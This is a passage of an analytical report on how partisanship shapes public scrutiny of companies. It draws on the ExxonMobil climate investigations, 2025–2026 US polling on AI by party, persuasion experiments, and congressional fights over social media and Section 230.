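The best-known experiment on this question, also led by Kahan, asked people to read a small table of results from an invented study of bans on carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 cities without a ban and rose in 21. The ban looks successful at first because 223 is the biggest number, but crime fell in 75 percent of the cities with a ban and 84 percent of those without, so the correct answer is that cities with a ban did worse. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so that the correct answer favoured the ban.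 People who were good at mathematics usually got the answer right when it suited their politics, but their skill no longer helped them when it did not.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated this study with 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original. It covered gun control and four other topics, and used a sample that one of the original researchers agreed was representative enough. Skill with numbers helped people equally whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the bias appeared among the less numerate half but not clearly among the more numerate half, the reverse of what Kahan's theory predicts.

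People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their party, and most of that advantage remained after the researchers allowed for what participants already believed. So some people do seem to reason less carefully when the conclusion is unwelcome.

None of the five topics was climate change, where the results are mixed. Stagnaro and colleagues list one independent team that reproduced the original result, six that failed to, and three with mixed results. The team that reproduced it studied climate risk in an Australian sample. But *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, a later study, finds that people who are good with numbers made smaller errors overall and were no more inclined than others to err in the direction of their own attitudes.

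The evidence that partisanship biases how people judge facts is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that the bias is worst in clever people is weak. That is encouraging for public scrutiny, because regulators, reporters and well-informed voters do much of the checking of accusations. The bias is also modest when people are given a table of figures. But voters rarely see one. They usually hear about a company's failure from a politician or a news outlet, so their judgment depends on whom they trust.

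### The ExxonMobil investigations

In September 2015 the small non-profit news organisation InsideClimate News began publishing a series about climate research inside Exxon, which became ExxonMobil after a merger in 1999. The *Los Angeles Times* published related findings the next month with a reporting project at Columbia University's journalism school. Company scientists had warned executives about carbon dioxide in the late 1970s, and Exxon had run a serious research programme. It later paid for public messages that stressed doubt about the science.

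The reporters relied on former employees and old documents. Some of the papers were in archives in Texas and Canada that outsiders could visit, so the company's many political opponents could have found them earlier. The reporters were not working for a political party, but charities founded by the Rockefeller family, which wanted action on climate change, had helped to fund both projects. ExxonMobil's defenders emphasized this funding.

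Researchers soon checked the claim that Exxon had said different things in private and in public. A 2017 study by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, cited by Van Boven and colleagues, compared the company's internal documents and scientific papers with its "advertorials", paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times*. In about four in five internal documents, Exxon acknowledged that people were warming the climate, but it expressed doubt in about four in five advertorials.

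Official action began along party lines. Eric Schneiderman, New York's Democratic attorney general, subpoenaed ExxonMobil in November 2015. The following March he held a press conference with other attorneys general, nearly all of them Democrats, at which Massachusetts and the US Virgin Islands announced investigations too. Al Gore appeared with them, which was a strong party cue because Republicans had associated climate change with him for two decades.

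In June 2016, thirteen Republican attorneys general responded with a letter arguing that if playing down climate change could be fraud, so could exaggerating it. In July, Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, subpoenaed eight environmental groups, Schneiderman and Maura Healey, the Massachusetts attorney general. He called the investigations a threat to free speech and demanded the recipients' communications about them. Schneiderman and Healey refused to comply. Smith subpoenaed both again in 2017, but the House never forced them to hand anything over.

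Smith's subpoenas directed Congress's power at the people examining ExxonMobil. But political rivalry also brought out some facts about the investigators. A conservative legal group used public-records requests to obtain emails showing that a climate campaigner and an environmental lawyer had privately briefed the attorneys general before the press conference. Like the second voter in the calculation above, anyone inclined to distrust the investigation now had a fair reason to, although the briefings did not make the charges against ExxonMobil false.

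In the New York investigation, ExxonMobil handed over millions of pages of documents, and the state discovered that Rex Tillerson, the company's former chief executive, had used a second email account under the name Wayne Tracker. The lawsuit that New York brought in 2018 accused the company of telling investors that it assumed one future cost of carbon emissions while using lower figures in its own planning. The case had little to do with the research of the 1970s. In December 2019 the judge ruled that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil misled investors, but he added that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission had already closed its own inquiry without taking action.

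New York lost on the evidence, and no Republican official could stop it from suing, so party hostility cannot explain that defeat. But it may have influenced the choice of target. A prosecutor who has announced an investigation beside Al Gore would be embarrassed to drop it, and might settle for a weaker case on another subject. No document proves that this happened in New York.

The most precise evidence on what the company knew came later, from academics. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the temperature forecasts that company scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed, and judged 63 to 83 percent of them accurate. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of independent researchers. ExxonMobil has long denied that it misled anyone, and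 points out that its scientists published much of their work openly. They did, and this helped Supran and colleagues check the forecasts, but it does not explain why the company told newspaper readers something different in its advertorials.

Congress released oil companies' internal documents only through committees that Democrats controlled. House Democrats opened an inquiry into the industry in 2021, issued subpoenas and published company emails in 2022. The inquiry ended when Republicans won the House, but Democrats still controlled the Senate and helped publish more of the material in 2024.

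Other lawsuits are still going on. Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil in 2019, and the state's highest court let the case continue in 2022. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, for the local costs of climate change. The companies argue that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, overrides such claims under state law, as Drugmand (2026) explains in *Climate Deception Suit Comes To The Supreme Court*. Boulder disagrees and also argues that the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 5 October 2026, should not be hearing it. More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026), an article from the news organisation that began the story in 2015.

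Boulder filed its suit in 2018. The Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group that supports these lawsuits, says in *Supreme Court justices question Big Oil's bid to escape climate deception lawsuits* (2026) that the justices will decide whether the case can move toward discovery and trial. In discovery, each side must hand over evidence, so after eight years Boulder has not yet reached the stage where it could obtain many of the companies' files.

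Partisan pursuit of ExxonMobil has therefore produced documents but apparently no penalty for misleading the public. Reporters had published the most important documents before any attorney general acted, and most of what New York collected never became public. But the reporting might have faded within months if Democratic officials had not taken it up. The company has also spent money and attention defending itself for ten years, which other companies may have noticed. Nobody can say whether a bipartisan effort would have won more, because almost no Republican official joined in.

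### What differs in the case of AI

By the time reporters found the Exxon papers in 2015, the climate dispute had been hardening for decades. Most voters had long known which side their party was on, so they already associated accusations against oil companies with one party. AI companies became prominent only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the parties' positions on them are much less settled. Party cues may therefore have less influence on how people judge AI companies for now, but that can change. In the newspapers Chinn and colleagues studied, climate coverage went from featuring mostly scientists to featuring mostly politicians within about twenty years. The same shift could happen faster with AI, because politicians were arguing about the technology almost from the start.

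Another difference is that climate scientists broadly agree that people are warming the planet, while AI researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced models are. Researchers can therefore identify voters who have the facts wrong about climate change, and newspapers can check politicians' claims against an accepted answer. A voter who doubts a warning about AI may be following a party cue or may agree with a different group of experts. Disputes about specific AI failures, such as the Hugging Face breach, are easier to settle.

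The oil industry is also tied mainly to one party. It has donated mostly to Republicans for decades, and it employs many people in states that vote Republican. Mickey Edwards, a former Republican congressman, told Van Boven and colleagues that coal miners heard Democratic climate policy as a plan to put them out of work. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, have allies and critics in both parties, so Democrats and Republicans could each find reasons for or against investigating them.

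Exxon's research stayed largely out of public view for more than thirty years, and the harm it described came on slowly. But an AI company's failure can hurt another company within days, as happened to Hugging Face. That company then has its own records and a strong reason to find out what happened, whichever party its managers support.

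## How far American voters divide by party on AI

American voters in both parties worry about AI and want more rules for it. They divide much more sharply over which politicians should write those rules, so the party gap in a poll can be 1 point or 65 points depending on the question. Both attitudes matter for scrutiny because someone who hears that an AI company hid a failure judges the claim partly by what they think of AI and partly by what they think of the accuser.

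### Worry about AI

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Nearly equal shares of Republicans (50 percent) and Democrats (51 percent) were more concerned than excited, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.

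The parties had reached that level from opposite directions. Democratic concern rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025, while Republican concern fell 9 points after 2023, from about 59 percent. Pew may have polled as the two trends were crossing, in which case Democrats should have been the more worried party by 2026.

Polls from September 2026 fit that expectation. In a YouGov poll conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A week later, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults and found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing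 too fast*, 2026).

But in July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) had found almost no difference between the parties. In its survey, 84.2 percent of Republicans, 85.2 percent of Democrats and 86.8 percent of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society.

These results can all be right, because a question about whether a risk exists doesn't measure how strongly people feel about it. If 85 in every 100 people in each party see some risk, 53 of the 100 Democrats and only 29 of the 100 Republicans could still call it very serious.

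Events between July and late September may also have widened the gap. AI leaders publicly called for a slowdown in September, and President Trump attacked "doomers" online days before YouGov began its interviews, as Rothschild (2026) notes in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. Trump's attack gave Republican voters a clear party cue. Because the pollsters asked different questions, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the cue and how much from the wording.

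Republican opinion seems unsettled. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from a progressive polling project, subtracts the share of people with an unfavourable view of AI from the share with a favourable one. Among Republicans, this score was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in early October. The low point came while people inside the industry were warning of disaster, so some Republicans may have taken those warnings seriously despite Trump's scorn. The recovery followed a summit at which Trump argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, although 59 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Sampling error could also explain much of the movement. If Navigator interviewed about 400 Republicans each time, that error alone could shift the score by up to about 13 points between two polls.

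Democrats are also more worried than Republicans about their own jobs. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 50 percent of employed Democrats feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans.

### Support for rules

Majorities in both parties want more regulation, but the gap between them varies widely across the five questions in the table below. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May about putting the public interest first. The AI Policy Institute, a group in Washington, asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Annenberg asked whether the government had done enough. The figures on stricter regulation and on data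 centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers, come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October, which the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 covered in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public interest should come first | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
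| The government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| The government should limit the building of data centres | 69% | 43% | 26 |

The gap between the parties is smallest for a goal that hardly anyone would reject. It is much wider when people are asked to fault the government, which in early 2026 meant a Republican president and Congress. Even so, 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Many Republicans will therefore criticise their own side over AI, at least in polls.

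*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 86 percent of adults would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent opposed the idea. If Republicans are 35 percent of adults, most of them supported the standards however the answers split by party. Even if everyone who did not support the standards was a Republican, 60 percent of Republicans did support them.

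Voters are more divided when slowing AI could mean falling behind China. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether to slow down if the United States might lose its lead. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize that lead (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Nine months earlier, 8 in 10 voters had told Fox News that they preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep the country ahead of rivals such as China (Balara 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Opinion may have changed in between, but the questions also differed. Fox presented staying ahead as a reason for speed, while Politico asked people to accept that the country might fall behind.

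The AP-NORC poll found the same difference in priorities. Republicans cared more about competing with China and Democrats more about the environment, though similar shares of each party wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. In the May Fox poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. A Republican could therefore believe a report that a model failed a safety test and still oppose delaying its release, because a Chinese company might release a similar model first. Pollsters who asked only about the delay could wrongly conclude that this voter didn't believe the report.

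Some of the polls that find the broadest agreement come from groups that want regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes party differences as "negligible", although the institute's own question about reviewing models before release found a 12-point gap between the parties. The institute's *New Polling* (2026), which publicises an earlier survey, quotes an official of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, calling for AI legislation "now".

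The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also has a stake, since it has publicly opposed preemption. Toscano and Stone (2026) describe its survey of almost 6,200 Americans in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. About 80 percent of voters nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Support was strong among both Trump voters and those who had voted for Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024. The institute says it worded its questions as neutrally as it could, but a question about harm to children tends to draw agreement regardless of who asks it. The broader finding that both parties' voters want more regulation is more reliable, because Reuters/Ipsos and Annenberg also found it.

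### Trust in the government to regulate AI

Voters who want AI rules may still distrust the officials who would enforce them. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were about a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats, so Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country.

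When Pew asked a similar question from 17 to 23 February 2026, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) presents this as a reversal between the parties. The most obvious explanation is that a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president. If so, the parties could switch places again after the next change of president.

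This could affect whether people believe an official finding. If a regulator appointed by Trump cleared an AI company of hiding a failure, many Democrats might suspect the regulator of favouring the company, and Republicans might suspect the same under a Democratic president. Party cannot explain all the distrust, though, since 61 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in the government while their own party was running it.

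### Opinions of particular companies

Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their trust in AI companies. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that in 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the Republican share had fallen to 53 percent and the Democratic share had risen to 65 percent, so a 1-point gap had become a 12-point gap in the other direction. The overall figure does not show this shift because it was 59 percent in both years.

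In the Axios Harris Poll 100, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. By comparison, the ten companies with the best reputations had an average gap between the parties of 2.3 points, according to a separate Axios article (2026).

Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic differed by only 1 point, and the company ranked 15th, far above OpenAI at 68th. The small gap is surprising because the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If Republican voters always followed their leaders, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. But The Washington Times notes that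 2026 was the company's first year in the ranking, so the poll can't show whether its reputation among Republicans had fallen.

Many voters may also not have known about the dispute. In Navigator's October poll, 83 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 65 percent with Sam Altman, OpenAI's. A Caltech survey found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally aware of the biggest technology companies but not of the specialist AI companies. Comparing the parties' opinions of a little-known company is therefore risky, because the Democrats who recognise its name may be unusual in different ways from the Republicans who do.

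Voters divide more clearly by party over famous executives. Navigator put the net rating of Elon Musk, who owns X and founded xAI, at −20 among all Americans but +31 among Republicans. It put Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at −26 overall and −12 among Republicans, so voters in either party are unlikely to defend him. People who heard a serious charge against xAI would already have strong feelings about Musk, while most people who heard one against Anthropic would have no opinion of its leader to defend.

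Democrats may dislike OpenAI because of its failures, its effect on jobs or Altman's appearances with Trump, and the Axios Harris ranking doesn't show which of these reasons matter. Axios published the ranking in May 2026, two months before OpenAI admitted causing the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI falls as far among Republicans as among Democrats in the next ranking, that would suggest voters in both parties responded to the same evidence.

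### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls disagree on which party has the advantage on AI. A *New York Times* and Siena poll released on 15 September 2026 found Republicans ahead by 42 to 40 percent, a lead within the margin of error. AI was the only subject in the poll on which Republicans led, Rothschild reports. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters interviewed the same week. Rasmussen's polls have often leaned Republican, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias towards Democrats.

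In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. In Navigator's poll, conducted from 1 to 5 October, 32 percent trusted the Democrats more, 23 percent trusted the Republicans more and 44 percent trusted neither or were unsure. The table below leaves out everyone who did not choose a party.

| Poll | Chose a party | Share of these who chose Democrats |
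|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | 82% | 49% |
| AP-NORC | 44% | 52% |
| Navigator | 55% | 58% |

The polls differ more in how many people picked a party than in which party they picked. People with weak opinions often choose a side when a pollster presses them, but say "neither" if the question offers that answer. Navigator's question also named Trump alongside the Republicans, which may have reduced support for the party, since 52 percent of the poll's respondents disapproved of his handling of AI.

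Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party trusted neither. Only 20 percent of Navigator's respondents trusted neither party on immigration or were unsure, less than half the figure for AI.

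The 65-point gap comes from an Annenberg survey question about whether Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight subjects. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have done better. The gap is easy to misread because naming two recent rivals for the presidency makes the question a lot like asking people how they voted. The same survey found a gap of only 24 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

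The 65-point gap was also the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI, 22 percent of each party said Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration. The survey suggests that AI was less partisan than other subjects, but that attaching a famous politician's name to AI can divide people who otherwise partly agree.

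### Experiments with messages and candidates

Polls normally ask everyone the same question, so they cannot easily show whether a messenger changes what people believe. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people different messages or messengers, and several studies have come close to doing so for AI.

Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians about what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs. They grouped people statistically by patterns in their answers and found four groups, according to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). Some people expected AI to help workers and lower prices, and favoured retraining. Others expected companies to replace workers to save money, and wanted the government to slow or prevent job losses.

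These beliefs tended to match people's party preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could exploit the divide. The survey was taken at one time, so it cannot show whether voters got their beliefs from their party or already held them for other reasons. The questions were about AI's economic effects, and voters who disagree about those could still agree that a particular company had been reckless.

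Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that voters may still be open to persuasion. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy). Some read a fictitious politician's prediction that AI and automation would create jobs. Others read that the technology would destroy jobs, or a balanced statement, or nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene.

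Among people who read neither statement, 64 percent wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement raised support by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The optimistic statement had an effect only on people who were already pessimistic, and the pessimistic one made optimists in particular more likely to mention job losses. If people had been protecting their existing opinions, they would have resisted the statement that contradicted those opinions. The researchers found no significant difference by political ideology or between the three countries.

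That is encouraging for scrutiny, but the experiment was an easy test. It varied the politician's statement but not the politician's party. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, whereas voters can skip a news story they dislike. The interviews also took place before Trump's return to office, when AI companies were less associated with a party. Roughly two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, the effect on their policy views had disappeared.

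The statements were also better at changing opinions than at getting people to act. The pessimistic one had no clear effect on people's willingness to sign a petition about AI, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced it by about 3 points. Around 43 percent of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. Even if voters believed a report of an AI failure, their anger might not force Congress to act.

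The Institute for Family Studies varied party labels by asking each respondent about either a Democratic or a Republican candidate who held one of three positions on AI. Respondents said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone report that both parties' voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans in the 17 states where Trump did best turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in the states where he did worst favoured them.

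A party label does not protect a candidate from criticism over AI, at least in a survey where disloyalty to the party has no consequences. Toscano and Stone go further and conclude that no pro-AI position wins votes for politicians, but their own finding about Republicans in Democratic states contradicts this.

Their survey also showed people statements about AI without naming the speakers, and 44 percent agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man. If the researchers had shown his name to some people at random, they could have tested party cues more directly by measuring how many Democrats stopped agreeing and how many Republicans started.

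In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied both the message and its source in a representative American survey. The messages were about racial bias in automated decisions, job losses to automation, or the social effects of systems like ChatGPT. Of the experiments, this one is the closest to the question of scrutiny, because racial bias is a real kind of AI failure. But it measures support for regulation, not whether people believe what they read.

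None of these polls or experiments shows whether voters would dismiss a reported AI failure because of its source. The research on climate policy gives reason to expect some effect, since people rated the same proposal differently depending on its sponsor's party. A direct test would give everyone the same report, such as an account of OpenAI's overlooked monitoring alert, and randomly attribute it to a Democratic or a Republican attorney general. Researchers would then ask people whether they thought the report was true and, separately, what the government should do.

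Such a test would need a large sample. Suppose the accuser's party changed the share of people who believed the report by 5 percentage points, from around half. A common rule of thumb for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, when a share p would otherwise believe the report, is

people per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

This gives 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,600 people per group. With two possible accusers and voters from two parties, the researchers would need four groups, or 6,400 people. Most of the 2026 polls that give a sample size had 1,000 to 2,200 respondents, so if a pollster had added the test to one of them, the pollster could have missed an effect large enough to matter.

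## What happened when the two parties attacked social media companies for opposite reasons

Most voters in both parties want stricter rules for AI companies, but that may not be enough for Congress to pass any. Both parties had also turned against social media companies by 2020, and Congress never changed the law they argued about most. Democrats complained mainly that the platforms left up harmful content, such as false claims about elections, while Republicans complained that they took down too much, especially conservative opinions.

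On a scale of content moderation, a platform at 0 removes no disputed posts and a platform at 10 removes them all. If a platform is at 5, Democrats want it at 8 and Republicans want it at 2, both parties are 3 points from what they want, so both criticise it. A law that moved it to 6 would please Democrats and annoy Republicans, and a law that moved it to 4 would do the reverse. If a law needs votes from both parties, the platform stays at 5. It would also stay there if Democrats came to want 10 and Republicans 0, although both would be angrier.

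AI companies could end up in the same position if Democrats complained that chatbots repeat falsehoods and Republicans complained that chatbots refuse to express conservative views.

### Three hearings in five months

The law in dispute was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A person defamed in a Facebook post can sue whoever wrote it but generally not Facebook. The law also gives platforms some protection when they remove posts.

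On 28 October 2020, six days before the presidential election, a Republican-led Senate committee questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Jack Dorsey of Twitter and Sundar Pichai of Google. Fortune (2020) reported that senators from both parties wanted to change or revoke Section 230 but disagreed about why.

The Republicans' main example was Twitter's decision to block a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. Senator Ted Cruz asked Dorsey "who the hell elected you" and accused him of acting like a Democratic campaign group, according to CBS News. Dorsey had already conceded that blocking links to the story was wrong, so the Republicans had a point. Democrats objected to the hearing itself. Senator Brian Schatz called it "bullying" for electoral purposes, CNN (2020) reported. Senator Jacky Rosen told the executives that Republicans had called the hearing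 to argue that tech companies were doing too much against disinformation, according to the *Rosen Transcript Following Questioning of Facebook, Twitter, and Google CEOs*, which her office published. She asked them instead about antisemitism, white supremacy and foreign disinformation.

Zuckerberg and Dorsey faced another Senate committee on 17 November. Axios' *Senate's tech CEO interrogation shows parties are worlds apart* describes Republicans asking for lists of the employees who had made particular moderation decisions. Democrats wanted the companies to moderate more. Senator Dianne Feinstein asked whether Twitter's labels on Donald Trump's false claims of victory went far enough, and Dorsey answered that Twitter wanted to give users context, not silence public figures. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for strong action against misinformation before Georgia's Senate elections. Zuckerberg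 promised to make Facebook's systems more robust, but Republicans who feared censorship had little reason to welcome that.

Republican hostility did bring new information to the public at this hearing, when Senator Josh Hawley revealed an internal Facebook tool called Centra, which he said tracked users across the platform without their permission. Facebook said it used the tool to investigate fraud and coordinated fake accounts. Axios pointed out that Democrats could see the same tool as a basic defence against trolls and disinformation, and the two parties could not agree that it was a failure on Facebook's part.

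By the time a House committee questioned the three executives on 25 March 2021, Trump's supporters had stormed the Capitol and Democrats controlled both chambers. Democrats asked whether the platforms bore some responsibility for the riot. Only Dorsey said yes, adding that other parts of the online world were also responsible. MPR News' *5 takeaways from Big Tech's misinformation hearing* reports that Zuckerberg blamed the rioters and the people who had spread the content, including Trump. Republicans mostly avoided discussing the riot. Some repeated the complaint about bias, but more asked about children, as did a few Democrats. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited research linking social media to teenage depression, but Zuckerberg said the research was not "conclusive".

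### Why Section 230 survived

Both presidential candidates in 2020 wanted to end Section 230. Joe Biden called for it to be revoked that January, and in December Donald Trump vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it left the law in place. Congress overrode the veto. Section 230 survived, so hostility from both parties was not enough to change it.

Schatz and the Republican senator John Thune tried to avoid the argument over which posts platforms should remove. Their bill would have made large platforms explain their moderation policies and quickly remove illegal content, and would have let the Justice Department and the FTC sue in more cases. Such a bill would hardly move the company in either direction on the imaginary scale, so both parties could have supported it. Zuckerberg described similar ideas, while Google and Twitter asked Congress to leave Section 230's liability shield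 unchanged. According to Roll Call's *Section 230 changes will be elusive despite pressure on tech CEOs*, even bipartisan proposals were unlikely to pass soon because the parties disagreed about what problem they were trying to solve.

Axios had thought the deadlock might break if Democrats won both Senate seats in Georgia. They won both, and for the next two years they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Section 230 did not change, because they had only 50 of the 60 Senate votes they needed.

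Repeal has since attracted support from both parties. The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which went to a Senate committee that December, had five Republican and five Democratic sponsors, including Hawley and Blumenthal. It would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Senators can agree on repeal without agreeing on what platforms should do afterwards, because judges and juries would decide that. But a company that could lose a lawsuit over any post might remove more posts, which is what many Republicans had complained about.

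Meanwhile, courts have weakened Section 230. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon criticise the ruling in *Section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, arguing that the law's main value was ending baseless cases before they became expensive. If they are right, small websites could suffer more than Meta, which can afford long trials.

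### Did Gmail hide Republican emails?

Outsiders could test some of the Republican claims of bias. At an earlier hearing, in July 2020, Representative Greg Steube told Pichai that his own father had stopped receiving his campaign emails in Gmail. The technology news organisation The Markup had examined how Gmail handled political email earlier that year. It found that Gmail often put political messages in a marketing folder and treated individual presidential candidates very differently, but it found no partisan bias.

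The Markup's test did not settle the matter. In 2022, computer scientists at North Carolina State University published a study of spam filtering that used more than 100 email accounts during the 2020 campaign. Gmail marked a larger share of Republican candidates' emails as spam, while Outlook and Yahoo marked a larger share of Democrats'. The researchers had no reason to think the companies had done this deliberately. The Federal Election Commission later dismissed a Republican complaint about Gmail's filtering.

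Steube could therefore have been right that emails were going missing, but wrong if he thought Google was hiding them on purpose. A filter can treat the parties unequally because of how campaigns write their emails or how recipients respond to them. The distinction between result and intention tends to get lost in a hearing, but it affects the remedy, because a faulty filter needs testing and repair rather than the penalty that deliberate favouritism would call for.

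To answer the broader charge that Facebook suppressed conservatives, journalists also looked at which posts were popular. The Markup reported that nine of the ten best-performing posts on the day of the July hearing came from conservative outlets. This makes it hard to argue that Facebook was burying conservative news in general, but it does not show whether moderators treated similar posts from left and right equally. Checking that would require comparing posts that broke the same rule.

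### The Facebook documents

The strongest evidence against a social media company came from an employee. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left, and the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. In one internal presentation, Facebook's researchers said Instagram, which the company owned, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

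Haugen testified on 5 October to a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. Both treated her as credible, and they later wrote a child-safety bill together. Six months earlier, Zuckerberg had told the House that the research on teenagers was inconclusive, so her documents gave both parties a reason to think the company had withheld information.

She also directed senators away from the question of which posts to remove. She argued that changing Section 230 to cover users' posts would be complicated, but that Facebook had complete control over the algorithms that determined what people saw. Republicans who feared censorship and Democrats who feared disinformation could both support a rule about algorithms or nighttime notifications.

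Haugen's disclosures better illustrate the effect of access to internal documents than the effect of party rivalry. It is unclear how senators would have reacted if the documents had concerned only election misinformation. She had also copied many documents on that subject, and they led to much less cooperation between the parties.

### Lawsuits by states of both parties

Attorneys general from eight states led the investigation that followed, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Four of the states leaned Republican (Florida, Kentucky, Nebraska and Tennessee) and four leaned Democratic (California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Vermont). In 2023, a group of 29 states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in federal court, and nine attorneys general sued in their own states. They accused Meta of designing features that addict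 children and hiding the harm from the public.

The states' approach also helped them avoid Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for posts their users write. New Mexico, which sued separately in December 2023, blamed Meta's own design choices and deceptive statements, as the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains. This legal theory also avoided the parties' disagreement about speech.

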